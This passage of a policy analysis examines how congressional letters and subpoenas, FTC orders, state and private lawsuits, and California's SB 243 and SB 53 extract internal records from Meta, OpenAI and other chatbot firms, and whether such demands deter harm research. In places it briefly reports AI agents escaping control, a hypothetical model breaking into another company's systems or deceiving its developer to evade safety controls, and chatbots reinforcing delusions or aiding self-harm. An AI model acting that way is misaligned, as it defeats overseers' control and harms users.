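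That left Congress with the documents but no precedent. According to Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege, Congressional Investigations* (2017), the decision "effectively wipes the slate clean". A committee suing a chatbot company could still quote Collyer's reasoning, and the Congressional Research Service still cites it. But a district court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and a vacated ruling carries even less weight.

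Judge David Tatel explained how a subpoena recipient in Ferrer's position could get a full appeal. The recipient has to disobey the court's order, be held in contempt, and appeal the contempt ruling. Cammisano did this in a 1981 case about a Senate subpoena. He lost, but the appeals court considered his objections. Ferrer complied, so he avoided the risk of contempt but lost his chance of a ruling on his objections.

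### The 2023 subpoenas and the threat against Zuckerberg

In December 2022, Jim Jordan, then the ranking member of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to ask about their contacts with the Biden administration over removing content. He became chairman in January, when Republicans took over the House. On 15 February 2023 he subpoenaed the five companies' chief executives, giving them until 23 March to comply.

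By July, Jordan was accusing Meta of withholding internal documents, and he scheduled a committee vote for 27 July on whether to hold Zuckerberg in contempt. Meta replied that it had cooperated in good faith and delivered more than 53,000 pages. It then provided more internal material, and Jordan called off the vote "for now". He said Meta had produced internal documents only after he announced the vote.

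The dispute never reached the House floor or a court, so it produced no ruling on whether the subpoena was valid. Still, the threat seems to have worked, since Meta gave ground before the committee voted. It did so even though prosecutors would have considered the case only if both the committee and the full House voted against Zuckerberg, and the Justice Department was then under a Democratic president who had no obvious reason to help Jordan.

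The companies that received letters from Democrats in 2026 could soon face subpoenas if Democrats gain the power to issue them. Jordan sent letters as a minority member and followed them with subpoenas about two months later, six weeks after he gained that power.

### How long compulsion takes

The table shows the time between a subpoena and the main delivery of documents. The Backpage figure starts from the first subpoena, and the tobacco companies' figure covers the larger set of privileged documents.

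| Dispute | Time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies, 1998 | 46 days | The chairman threatened contempt after the Supreme Court refused to help the companies |
| Meta, 2023 | About 5 months | The chairman scheduled a contempt vote |
| Backpage, 2015 to 2016 | About 14 months | A court ordered production and the Supreme Court refused to delay it |

If a committee subpoenaed a chatbot company on 1 February 2027 and the company gave in to a threat, these cases suggest that the main documents would arrive between mid-March and mid-July. If the company fought as Backpage did, the main documents would arrive in April 2028 and the rest that summer.

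A committee could save some of that time by starting with a narrow request. Backpage's second, narrower subpoena yielded the main documents in only about eleven and a half months, so this approach might bring the date forward to January 2028. Going to the full Senate sooner would also help, since more than four months passed between the subcommittee's November ruling and the Senate's vote, slightly longer than Collyer took to decide the case.

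Three disputes are too few for a reliable forecast, and the Senate may find a large AI company harder to compel than Backpage. The vote to sue Ferrer was unanimous, his objections were weak, and every court he asked refused to delay the main production of documents. An AI company could present stronger privilege claims and risk contempt of court to get a full appeal, which might add another year. It could also have supporters in the Senate who would block a lawsuit.

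A House committee can win the vote more easily than a Senate committee, but its lawsuit is less certain. The House took more than two years to obtain McGahn's interview, although a private company could not raise the arguments about presidential power that slowed his case. A House subpoena issued in February 2027 would expire on 3 January 2029, so a company that delayed for 23 months could outlast it unless the next House reissued it.

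## What have the companies disclosed, and under what pressure?

Letters from Congress have made very few internal records public. The most revealing documents about chatbots and children came from an August 2025 leak of Meta's chatbot rules and from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. Regulators have since ordered several AI companies to provide many of the records senators had requested, but most of the answers go to government lawyers, who keep them confidential.

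### What the letters yielded

Hawley gave Meta until 19 September 2025 to hand over the drafts, risk reviews and decision records behind its chatbot rules. Meta missed the deadline. In October it told Business Insider that a technical issue had delayed the documents, that it had since delivered a first batch, and that it would send more. It is unclear whether the batch included drafts and decision records or only finished policies.

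Even less is known about how the other companies responded:

- **OpenAI and Anthropic** sent partial replies to the House Democrats who wrote in August 2026 about escaped agents. It is unclear how either company answered the senators' letters about children in 2025.
- **Character.AI** told CNN in April 2025 that it was in contact with the offices of Padilla and Welch. It is unclear whether it met Hawley's deadline of 17 October.
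- **Google and Snap** had the same October deadline, and it is unclear whether either met it.
- **Microsoft and xAI** were among the companies that received the December 2025 letter, whose requests for commitments a company can answer without producing any records.

These gaps don't show that the companies refused, because neither side has to publish a reply to a letter and companies often answer confidentially through their lawyers. But parents and researchers can't tell whether a company answered every question or none. Hawley could have fixed this by publishing a list of which items each company answered, without releasing the answers.

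By comparison, Jordan's subpoenas about foreign speech rules went to some of the same companies and produced thousands of internal documents. Legal force probably explains part of the difference. The subject may also explain some of it, since a company has less to fear from publishing its arguments with European regulators than from publishing its research on suicidal teenagers.

### Five letters that Meta had not fully answered

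Three committee and subcommittee chairs have complained publicly about Meta's replies. On 11 March 2026 Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley told Zuckerberg that the company had not fully answered five letters from the previous year. The copy that Senator Grassley's office (2026) published lists their subjects:

- **14 April 2025:** reported efforts to silence the whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams
- **16 April:** allegations that Meta had targeted ads at teenagers based on their emotional state
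- **2 September:** bullying and sexual harassment of teenagers on Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual reality platform
- **10 September:** dealings with Chinese officials, and the security of WhatsApp users' data
- **16 September:** allegations that Meta had misrepresented the risks its platforms pose to young people

None of these letters is about chatbots. Hawley signed the March letter and could have added his own chatbot request to the list. He may have left it out because Meta was still sending him documents, or because the three senators were only following up on letters Grassley had signed.

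The oldest request had been pending for almost 11 months, so the senators used the whistleblowers' list of titles to ask for files by name. Meta can't easily claim not to understand such a request. They also asked Meta whether each allegation in a recent court filing was accurate, and set a deadline of 25 March. It is unclear whether Meta met it.

### The study behind a one-word answer

One allegation in that filing concerned the Judiciary Committee. In December 2020 the committee asked Facebook, as Meta was then called, among other written questions, whether it could determine if greater use of its platform by teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. The company answered "No," according to a *TIME* article that the senators quoted in their March letter.

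Meta studied a closely related question in a 2020 project code-named "Project Mercury", according to a Reuters report on the filing carried by Insurance Journal (2025). Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, these people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and said they compared themselves with others less. Meta stopped the work and did not publish the results. *TIME* dates the study's design to late 2019 and says it also covered Instagram.

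Meta said internally that the "existing media narrative" about Facebook had tainted the study's findings, but one researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the researchers had failed to overcome "expectation effects", Fast Company reported. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who already think it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. This is a real weakness, and researchers have no placebo to control for it. But Meta could have published the results with that warning, or run a better study.

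Meta's answer to the Senate is harder to defend. "No" might have been correct on a narrow reading, because the committee asked about increased use among teenage girls, while the study tested a week without the product and its published descriptions refer to users in general. However, the senators asked only about a correlation, and a candid company would have mentioned relevant research.

In their brief, Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Meta of lying to Congress and quote an internal study that found "Higher Facebook use is correlated with worse psychological states". If Meta had that result before December 2020, the narrow reading looks much weaker.

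The committee made evasion easier by asking what the company could "determine". If the committee had asked for every internal study on how use of the company's products related to depression or anxiety, the company would have had to produce the studies, refuse, or falsely claim to have none.

The public learned of the study on 21 November 2025, almost five years after the company's answer. Lawyers for school districts suing Meta and other social media companies had obtained the internal documents. Five senators wrote to Zuckerberg on 4 February 2026, in a letter published by Senator Britt's office (2026). They asked whether Meta would release the study's design and findings, what had stopped it from fixing the design and trying again, and whether it had ever halted research that linked its products to anxiety or depression. They signed as individual senators and asked for answers by 6 March.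 Meta does not appear to have replied publicly.

### Other routes to the same records

Congress is only one of several bodies seeking this kind of information. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Legal force | Subjects | Who sees the records | What has become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from Congress | None | Anything lawmakers choose to ask about | The lawmakers, who can publish them | Very little |
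| 6(b) order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Binding | Safety testing, engagement and data use at seven chatbot companies | The FTC, and Congress if it asks | The recipients and the topics |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Binding, but the FTC needs a court to enforce it | Security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy at OpenAI and Anthropic | The FTC, unless it brings a case | An outline of the demands |
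| State investigation or lawsuit | Binding, through state subpoenas or court orders | Possible violations of state consumer law | The state's lawyers, then the public if they file the records in court | Internal messages about Meta's chatbots |
| Private lawsuit | Binding, through court orders | Records relevant to the claims | The lawyers, then the public if they file the records in court | Extensive research on social media, including the deactivation study |
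| California's SB 243 | Binding | Suicide prevention by companion chatbots | The public | Safety protocols; the first annual reports are due in 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Catastrophic risks from the most powerful models | The public for some documents, state officials for others | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |

### The Federal Trade Commission

A 6(b) order requires a company to file a special report for an FTC study. In September 2025 the commission voted 3 to 0 to send these orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to the FTC (2025), the study covers how companies test for harm before and after release, make money from users' engagement, enforce age limits, approve characters, and use personal information from conversations.

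Much of this overlaps with Hawley's annex, and all five companies that received the annex also received an FTC order. The orders are dated 10 September, and PPC Land reported that companies had 45 days from delivery to respond. A company that received its order that day would have had until 25 October, about a week after Hawley's deadline. Any of the five would have had difficulty telling Hawley that compiling such information was impractical, because they were already doing it for the FTC.

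OpenAI promised to engage constructively with the FTC, and Character.AI said it looked forward to collaborating, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*. Companies tend to make such statements when they are required to respond, and a company that ignores a 6(b) order can face a lawsuit and daily fines.

A chatbot company that had run a study like Project Mercury would probably have to describe it to the FTC, since the orders cover testing for negative effects. The public might still never hear of it. Federal law restricts what the FTC can publish about a company's confidential business, so the commission usually combines the companies' answers in a report. Lennett, writing for Tech Policy Press, noted that the FTC had set no completion date for the chatbot study. Its earlier study of social media and video companies ran from December 2020 to September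 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

A congressional committee could ask the FTC for the companies' answers without waiting for the report or sending new letters. The FTC Act lets the commission give confidential information to a committee, as long as it notifies the company. Nextgov's *FTC orders leading AI companies to detail chatbot safety measures* reports that the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Guthrie and Pallone, welcomed the orders and called for further investigation. If Pallone becomes chairman in January, he could begin by requesting what the FTC already has.

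The commission's newer inquiry is more threatening. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas used to investigate possible violations of the law, whereas 6(b) orders are for studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, relied on an unnamed source for the details. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to send demands to outside organizations and make senior executives testify.

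CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations but declined to say more. The reported scope fits the summer's escaped agents better than the harms to children in Hawley's letters. The marketing materials could still be relevant to both issues, because the FTC can compare a company's safety promises with what its staff knew.

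A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw such a demand. These petitions are normally public, which may discourage companies from filing them. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The records usually stay confidential unless the FTC uses them in a case, so a settlement could keep most of them from becoming public.

### State investigations and lawsuits

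State attorneys general can investigate under their own consumer protection laws. In June 2026, New York and California led a group of states in an investigation of OpenAI. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* describes New York's subpoena, which covers advertising, engagement and retention, health data, activities involving minors and older people, and OpenAI's internal policies for its models. Hawley had sent a similar list nine months earlier, but the subpoena has legal force.

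OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The states generally keep what they receive confidential during an investigation, so the public usually sees it only if they sue.

Several states have sued AI chatbot companies. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls Kentucky's case against Character Technologies the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's office, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The allegation is unproven, but Florida can now demand any such warnings as evidence.

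On 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight more states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and helps users harm themselves and others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all of these states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

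OpenAI's response to the lawsuits included figures that senators had been trying to get. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company said teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. With the first figure, OpenAI answered, a year late, part of item 12 of Hawley's annex.

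Both figures are reassuring, but neither rules out a serious problem. If 95% of teenagers spent 5 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 5% spent 200 minutes, the average would be 14.75 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework in the afternoon and companionship at midnight would count among the nine in ten. Hawley had also asked for data on nighttime use, which would help identify such teenagers. OpenAI chose which figures to give reporters, and a judge could order it to provide the rest.

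### What New Mexico found

New Mexico has already obtained chatbot records by suing Meta. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought the case over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. On 26 January 2026, a court filing made some of Meta's internal messages public. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the messages showed that Zuckerberg had approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions.

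Other messages, from March 2024, suggested that Zuckerberg opposed parental controls for the chatbots while Meta's staff were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use. Storyboard18 reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, had warned that sexualized conversations could become a dominant use among teenagers. Zuckerberg did support blocking sexually explicit interactions for younger teens. Stone replied that New Mexico had relied on selected documents and misrepresented how Meta made its decisions.

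New Mexico's filing covered a broader set of decisions than the "decision trail" Hawley had requested five months earlier, but it contained some of the same information about who overruled whom. The full set of messages might reflect better on Zuckerberg, as Stone implied, and Meta could release it.

Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* reports that the state obtained these messages through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Companies can dispute what they have to provide, but unlike a dispute with a senator, a judge can settle it. New Mexico complained to the court that Meta had refused to fully produce its chatbot records, and Meta argued that they were irrelevant to the case and outside an earlier court order, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*.

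### What private lawsuits can reveal

The school districts' case against Meta is about social media, but it gives a good idea of what similar chatbot cases might uncover. Lieff Cabraser's brief is 235 pages long and draws on hundreds of internal documents and interviews under oath. Several of its details match the kinds of records that senators want from chatbot companies:

- **Night use.** Meta found that 43.3% of teenagers opened Instagram at least once a week between midnight and 4 a.m., and that 4.1% spent 18 minutes or more on it during those hours. These shares are much more useful than the averages Hawley requested.
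- **Use of safeguards.** Only 0.15% of young Facebook users were enrolled in its parental supervision tools. A company could truthfully tell a senator that it offers such tools without mentioning that almost nobody uses them.
- **Filters.** Meta's software deleted posts about self-harm automatically only if it was at least 94% certain that they broke the rules. For eating disorders, it deleted nothing automatically.

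The last detail also shows how sworn answers in a lawsuit can be used to check what a company told Congress. In 2021 Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, told senators that the company used AI to find content promoting eating disorders "and to remove it". The plaintiffs call this a lie. But Davis may have meant that software finds the posts and people remove them, and Meta's sworn answer described its current system, not the one it had in 2021. A senator who had the filter's written specifications could have asked Davis about this at the hearing.

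Zuckerberg's testimony raises a similar problem. When the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him, he agreed that he had told Congress three times under oath that he did not give teams goals for increasing the time people spend on Meta's platforms. The lawyers then produced internal goals of that kind, some for teenagers. Goals from 2014 to 2017 would not contradict a later statement about current practice, but the brief also cites targets for raising time on Instagram from 40 minutes per daily user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Stone said the plaintiffs had relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

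Lawyers usually have to keep evidence from discovery confidential until one side files it in court, and even then a judge can seal it. The TikTok section of the brief has a table showing the number of users aged 14 to 18 for each year, but every figure is blacked out in the public copy. TikTok also left out 13-year-olds, so even the lawyers have an incomplete version of the kind of figures Hawley wanted from chatbot companies.

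Judges can limit this secrecy. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in the same federal court. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge found many of the sealing requests too broad. For the documents she discussed, she refused to seal anything merely because a company called it confidential or proprietary, but she allowed redactions of employees' names and other personal details.

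Meta argued that the states could not sue over what its executives had told lawmakers, because the law protects people who petition the government. In the same order, the judge found evidence that Meta had also spread those messages in publicity campaigns, and held that repeating them to Congress did not make them immune. A chatbot company that misleads senators and then uses the same claims in its advertising could therefore face a state lawsuit as well as a criminal investigation.

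She also described how Meta tracks age, noting that Facebook automatically suspends an account if the user tries to change their birth date to one that would make them under 13. Item 13 of Hawley's annex covers changes that make a user older, but the order shows that Meta has at least some of the systems it would need to count them.

Lawsuits can be slow to reveal evidence. The public waited about three years for the brief after the social media cases were consolidated in 2022. Lawsuits can also end before all the evidence comes out. Levy reported that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Documents never filed or shown in court may remain confidential unless a settlement requires their release, as Minnesota's tobacco settlement did.

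Dozens of private lawsuits against OpenAI are now pending. The copyright case shows that a court can make OpenAI produce millions of conversations. Families whose children died would have more use for the company's risk assessments, test results and internal warnings. If the families' cases follow the timetable of the social media litigation, much of that evidence could appear in 2028 or later.

### California's reporting laws

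Reporting laws avoid this wait by requiring companies to disclose certain information without being asked. California passed two such laws in 2025, but neither would have required Meta to disclose a study like Project Mercury.

The first, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. Companies must publish their protocols for handling suicidal users. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of times they referred users to a crisis service. These reports must not include information that identifies users, and the office will publish data from them. Families can sue over violations.

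The number of referrals will be easy to misread, because a company whose chatbot missed every warning sign would report zero. The law would be more useful if it also required companies to estimate how many referrals their chatbots failed to make.

It may also be unclear which products the law covers. Its definition includes chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and excludes some that companies offer only for purposes such as customer service. The law clearly covers Character.AI and Replika. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover ChatGPT because ChatGPT is a general assistant, but that would be hard to argue about a product users confide in.

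The second law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

A risk is "catastrophic" if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm falls far below that threshold, so the law is much more relevant to the letters about escaped agents than to the letters about children.

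Even an escaped agent may not trigger California's reporting requirement. Companies normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone would count only in narrower cases, for example if it deceived its developer to get around safety controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the state must publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027.

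According to Curi, a White House task force announced a broader rule in October 2026, telling AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. It is unclear whether Congress or the public will see those reports.

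## Do document demands discourage companies from studying harm?

Document demands probably discourage companies from studying harm, but the evidence is indirect. Former Meta researchers have testified that the company's lawyers restricted research on children after a whistleblower disclosed internal studies in 2021. Meta denies this, and the case involved a leak rather than a document demand. OpenAI has kept publishing safety research while under investigation, although it chooses what to publish.

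### Why a company might prefer not to know

A company that measures harm creates evidence that others can use against it. Suppose the maker of a companion app considers studying whether heavy use makes teenagers lonelier. If the study finds that it does, the company must change a profitable product or explain to senators and juries why it didn't. If the company never runs the study, it can truthfully say it has no such evidence.

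*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) describes a case in which a company's internal research contradicted what it had told Congress. Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, studied Facebook Marketplace, where users buy and sell goods. In one study, 0.2% of users reported stolen goods in a month, or about two million reports among roughly a billion shoppers. According to his testimony, Facebook had told Congress that it could not estimate the problem, and he gave senators his research to show that it could. Without that research, they would have had little evidence to challenge the company's claim.

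A company that fears its research will be used against it can do less research, put less in writing, or have its lawyers commission studies in the hope of making them privileged. Congress is only one source of that fear. R.J. Reynolds was already worried about lawsuits over its research in 1969, long before Congress subpoenaed the tobacco industry's papers. Letters requesting documents probably deter research less than subpoenas do, since a company can decline the requests.

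Avoiding research into harm can also hurt a company. It can't fix a fault it hasn't noticed, and having few records doesn't always protect it, as Backpage found in court.

### What the former Meta researchers said

On 9 September 2025, a week before the hearing on chatbots, Sattizahn and another former Meta researcher, Cayce Savage, testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee's privacy and technology subcommittee. Savage had led research on children's safety in virtual reality (VR), where people meet one another as animated characters.

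Both said that Meta tightened its control over research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal findings about teenagers' mental health in 2021. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Hidden Harms* (2026), Sattizahn said that lawyers or managers monitored every stage of a study. He said they limited the topics, questions and methods, ordered researchers to erase data they considered too sensitive, and changed or removed findings before publication. He added in his written statement that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

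One of his examples comes close to testing the deterrence argument directly. In a survey, 44% of VR users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. The harm caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. According to Sattizahn, Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

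Savage (2025) gives a similar account in *Statement of Cayce Savage*. Meta assigned her a lawyer, who told her what she could study and checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they became public. She told senators that she could not say what percentage of children in VR were bullied or sexually solicited, because Meta would not let her find out.

The most serious allegation is about destroying evidence. PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025) summarizes a *Washington Post* report about an interview in Germany, in which a teenage boy told Sattizahn that strangers had sexually propositioned him in VR. Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording of the interview deleted, and the final report left out the boy's specific claims.

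The researchers also relied on documents. Five other current and former employees joined Sattizahn's disclosure. The Federalist's *Meta Muzzled Child Safety Findings On Virtual Reality Platforms, Researchers Tell Congress* (2025) cites a *Post* report that four whistleblowers gave Congress a "trove of documents" that May. At the hearing, Blumenthal said that documents given to senators' offices described a "social issues protocol", under which Meta restricted research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child trafficking by labeling them "sensitive".

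Meta rejected the allegations. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) quotes a company spokeswoman, Dani Lever, who said that a few examples had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and that Meta had no blanket prohibition on research about children under 13. Both witnesses told the committee that Meta's response was untruthful. But their accounts are compatible with there being no blanket ban, because they described lawyers refusing particular studies and questions.

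Grassley said at the hearing that Meta fired Sattizahn six months after he raised concerns about its compliance with children's privacy law. That could make Sattizahn a biased witness, a victim of retaliation, or both. Still, the two accounts agree on the main points, and the crime-fraud ruling against Meta in Washington, D.C., the month after the hearing gives them some support.

Their testimony also suggests that exposure can lead to more safety work. In 2022, Savage became Meta's first researcher dedicated to children's safety in its VR software. That was a year after Haugen's disclosure and eight years after Meta bought the headset maker Oculus. Savage said Meta built parental supervision features for VR only because regulators pressured it, although she thought it rushed them. If she is right, outside pressure made Meta do more about children's safety while also making it more careful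 about what it learned.

Companies can also drop awkward research even if their internal research has not recently been exposed. Before Haugen came forward, Meta had already stopped its study of people who gave up Facebook, for reasons that are still in dispute.

### Have chatbot companies gone quiet?

Little of the Meta testimony is directly about chatbots. Sattizahn never worked on Meta's chatbot team, and both witnesses had left before the company's recent push into AI.

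OpenAI is a better test because it has faced letters from Congress, a binding order from the Federal Trade Commission and dozens of lawsuits. Yet it has kept publishing unflattering figures, such as its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning and its models' test scores on self-harm and eating disorders. A company set on avoiding damaging evidence would have withheld those figures or never measured them.

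But most of these publications report tests of how a model replies, and a company can often improve a bad score with its next update. A study showing that months of ordinary use made teenagers dependent on a chatbot would be far more damaging, since the company might have to change the product itself. If fear of disclosure discourages any research, it is probably this kind. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because a company doesn't announce the studies it decides not to do.

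Meta's staff were still warning in writing about sexualized chatbots in 2024, so the restrictions that followed Haugen's disclosure had not silenced everyone. New Mexico later used some of those messages in court, which may lead other companies to discuss such concerns by phone instead of in writing.

Staff may also avoid studying harm because they fear for their jobs. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her firing, a researcher who hears about the case might hesitate to propose a study that managers won't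 like.

### Asking about research that never happened

In item 2 of his September 2025 annex, Hawley tried to put pressure on companies that avoid studying harm. He asked each company to describe all its efforts and proposals to study how its chatbots affect children, to say whether any were "suppressed, delayed, or discontinued", and to identify the people and departments involved. He may have got the idea from the Meta hearing he had attended nine days earlier.

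The word "proposals" is the most useful part of the demand. If a researcher proposes a study of dependency and a lawyer rejects it, the company still has a rejected proposal to explain, even though it has no results to disclose. A manager who knows that senators might ask about that decision has an incentive to approve the study, or at least to write down a good reason for refusing.

The weak part is the word "suppressed". Few companies would say that they suppressed a study, when they could say that its method was poor or its budget too small. A neutral version would be harder to avoid:

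> List every proposal since 1 January 2023 to study how the company's chatbots affect users under 18. For each, give the date, question and method, and state whether the company approved, changed, paused, stopped or rejected it. Give the job titles of the people who decided, and produce documents sufficient to show their reasons. State how many employees worked mainly on such research each year.

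The last sentence is meant for companies that discourage proposals altogether. If managers tell researchers in person not to bother, a company can truthfully report that it rejected nothing. Having no proposals would look much worse if the company also had no one to make them. A company might still withhold some of the reasons as legal advice.

Even if Congress obtained every file Meta has, it would not learn the percentage that Savage wanted to measure, because nobody collected the data. When senators questioned her, she could tell them only that such harms were "not uncommon". A survey today would cover different children using a different version of the product.

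Chatbot companies have an advantage here because conversations leave a written record. If a company has kept its logs, it could still measure how often its chatbot mishandled messages about self-harm two years ago, but not how lonely those users felt at the time. Congress can't use a document request to make a company analyze its logs, so it would need the company's agreement or a new law.

### Making it safer to find out

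Congress could reduce companies' incentive to avoid studying harm by requiring the research, making it less risky for them, or giving it to someone else.

**Mandatory assessments** are the most direct remedy. If every chatbot company had to measure the same harms in the same way each year, none could gain by avoiding the research, and legislators could compare the results. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would place related duties on AI companies. The draft, the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), puts its sections on transparency and independent audits under the governance of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, so they may do little about companion apps. It would also override state laws for three years,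 according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A set form could lead companies to study only what it covers. A form that asked whether a product had parental controls would have made Meta's VR headsets look safer, although Savage said few people use such features. Congress could require companies to report how many families use each safeguard and let a regulator change the questions every year, but the form would still cover only dangers that someone had already thought of.

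Legal protection for good-faith research would let a company look for problems with less fear of the results. For example, a law could bar plaintiffs from using a study as evidence if the company promptly reported it to a regulator and fixed what it found. This would hurt families like the Raines and the Garcias, who may need that research to prove their cases. Companies would also be tempted to label embarrassing records as research.

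A narrower rule would work better. It could reduce regulatory fines for companies that find and fix a problem, while leaving the studies available to courts and Congress. But it would do little to reassure a company that mainly worries about private lawsuits.

Outside researchers have less reason than companies to avoid unfavorable findings. A law could override terms of service that forbid safety testing and give approved researchers access to anonymized data. It could also require companies to admit embedded assessors, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can choose the assessors and restrict what they see or publish, and assessors who hope to be invited back may be reluctant to criticize. A legal right of access would help, but the assessors' reports would also be evidence, so companies might keep their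 most sensitive discussions from the assessors.

**Whistleblower protection** is the remedy that senators have developed furthest. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors, including Hawley. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law, and would bar contracts from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration, according to Sayidali and colleagues. California's SB 53 protects employees only when the danger meets the law's much higher threshold for catastrophic risk, and late amendments narrowed the group of employees it covers, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

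Grassley's bill went to the HELP Committee, and the tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The government watchdog group POGO (2026) reported in September that the Senate had failed, in a 50 to 46 vote, to bring its defense bill to the floor, so senators had probably not voted on the amendment by then. As of 5 December, House and Senate negotiators had not released their final text. If the protections don't become law by 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

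The case of former Meta executive Sarah Wynn-Williams shows what a whistleblower can face without such a law. Senator Hawley wrote in a July 2026 letter that an arbitration order bars her from criticizing Meta, even if what she says is true, and exposes her to severe financial penalties. He asked Meta to name everyone it has pursued since 2016 under similar contract terms.

Whistleblowers can reveal that a company blocked a study, which a document request might miss. But a researcher may struggle to show that a danger is "substantial and specific" if the company stopped them from measuring it. Stronger protection for whistleblowers could also make companies more secretive. Savage said Meta justified its restrictions after Haugen's disclosure as a way to keep researchers out of future leaks, and she worried that her own testimony would put her former colleagues' work at risk.
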